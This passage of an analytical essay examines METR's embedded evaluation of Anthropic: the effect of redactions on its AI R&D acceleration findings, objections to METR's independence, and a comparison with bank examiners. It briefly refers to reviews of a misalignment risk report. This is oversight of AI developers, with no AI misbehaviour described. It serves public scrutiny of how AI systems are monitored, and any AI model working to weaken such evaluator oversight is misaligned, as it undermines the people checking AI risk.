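The published evidence doesn't settle the question. METR's main benchmark analysis gave an acceleration of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how difficult the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well. METR's view that the true figure was around two therefore rested partly on evidence that readers can't see, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its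 judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions aren't always this damaging. When METR (2026) reviewed a different Anthropic report in March, it found five redactions and thought that disclosing the hidden material would hurt the company somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it redacted nothing. The reviewers had seen only the internal report, so there was less to hide. A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how it will use them, and evaluators who see more will also find more that the company wants to keep secret.

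The November assessment isn't a clean test of the new arrangement either. METR's access began two months before Anthropic announced the October terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it has since described. If METR's embedded team faces fewer redactions in 2027, the narrower terms will have made a difference.

Anthropic has not disputed the findings. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full report. Replying for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company "broadly" agreed with METR but could not provide the missing material.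 White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing.

Byrne replied the same day in a letter (2026), also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepts that Anthropic may have good reason to keep the material from its competitors, but not that this justifies withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. Bank supervisors likewise read internal papers that the public doesn't see.

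It is harder to tell whether the findings changed what Anthropic did. A question in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), tabled on 30 November, refers to Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Neither the question nor the minister's answer gives a reason for the pause, so the pause can't be credited to METR.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic, however good its work is. Gyges wrote the post four days after Amodei's essay, before Anthropic had published its terms, and raised four main objections.

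Gyges considers personal ties the most serious threat to METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet accountants' independence standards.

The second objection is about money. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR seems to have mostly ended its financial ties to Coefficient, but Gyges points to a recent $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded.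 Gyges suspects that the donors always intended the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

The other two objections are that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can remove METR's staff whenever it likes.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, turns the last point into a case against self-regulation. He argues that bank supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it, and that monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for those jobs. If their pay matches Anthropic's, he says, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the arrangement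 to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

METR addresses some of this through disclosure. It published the social ties that Gyges quotes, and it states in each review what the company could redact and whether the redactions mattered. It has also become less dependent on any single donor of that size. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times the RAND grant. Anthropic says some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so in practice nobody outside would see it without a trusted evaluator. The company also says evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially.

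The objection about headcount is the weakest, because the New York Fed used teams of about 13, plus some specialists, to supervise banks with far more employees than Anthropic has. Six evaluators are few, but supervisors everywhere choose what to look at. The comparison with Arthur Andersen is also unfair in one respect, because METR takes no cash from Anthropic, whereas Enron paid Andersen.

The social ties are harder to dismiss, although METR's record doesn't look like that of a captured organisation. It has said that one risk report failed to support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold when the company said it hadn't. But METR agreed both times that the actual risk was low, and in November much of the evidence had several plausible readings. If friendship led an evaluator to choose the reading more favourable to Anthropic, the public couldn't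 tell, because Anthropic has redacted the evidence.

### Compared with a bank examiner

Amodei's comparison with banking holds up well for access and poorly for almost everything else.

| | American bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The law requires the bank to admit examiners and answer them | None | None |
| Tenure | Permanent oversight, with staff rotating between banks | Ongoing, for as long as Anthropic allows | Short pilots, such as six weeks or four months |
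| Pay | A salary from the agency | A salary from METR, which takes no cash from AI companies | Varies; Transluce takes no payment |
| Confidentiality | Findings stay secret from the public | Findings are public, apart from redactions | Findings are mostly public, after OpenAI's review |
| After a bad verdict | A lower rating, closer scrutiny, blocked mergers or a formal order | Public criticism | Public criticism, and in Transluce's case a full report to a board committee |

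Unlike a bank, which can't replace its examiner with another, a developer that grants access voluntarily can choose who gets it. Three days before Amodei's essay, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

In the theory of relational contracts, the concern was that the supervisor would break its promises, but here it is that the company will break its promise to keep giving evaluators access after a bad review. Anthropic made this commitment so publicly that expelling METR would embarrass it. But OpenAI's experience suggests that a company may be able to bear the embarrassment. Altman promised employee-like access, but OpenAI delivered less and got some critical press coverage.

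An evaluator may therefore soften its criticism to protect its access. Bank examiners have other reasons to be lenient, but they don't have to worry that the bank will throw them out.

A bank examiner can criticise a bank in private and use legal powers if the bank ignores the criticism. METR has no such powers, so it relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on a company. The public therefore learns far more about the company than it does about any bank, but employees also have a reason to be careful about what they say to the embedded evaluators.

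The largest difference is in the consequences of a bad review. In the earlier example, the unmeasured work cost Alder $10 million, so even an evaluator who never made a mistake could get Alder to do it only if a good review was worth at least $10 million more than a bad one. A supervisor's opinion can easily be worth that much to a bank with a merger pending. How much a review matters to an AI developer depends on whether customers, investors or politicians read it and care. They might, particularly before a stock market listing like the one Anthropic is preparing, but METR can't make the consequences larger for a careless company or smaller for a diligent one.

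Voluntary access can penalise the more open company. Anthropic let METR see more than OpenAI has so far agreed to show its assessors, and METR's report then prompted alarm about Anthropic and calls for new regulation. A rival that offers a six-week pilot with a short list of approved employees runs less risk of such a finding. Readers who compare the two sets of reports may conclude that the company with more published problems is less safe, when the difference may only be that its evaluators had more access.
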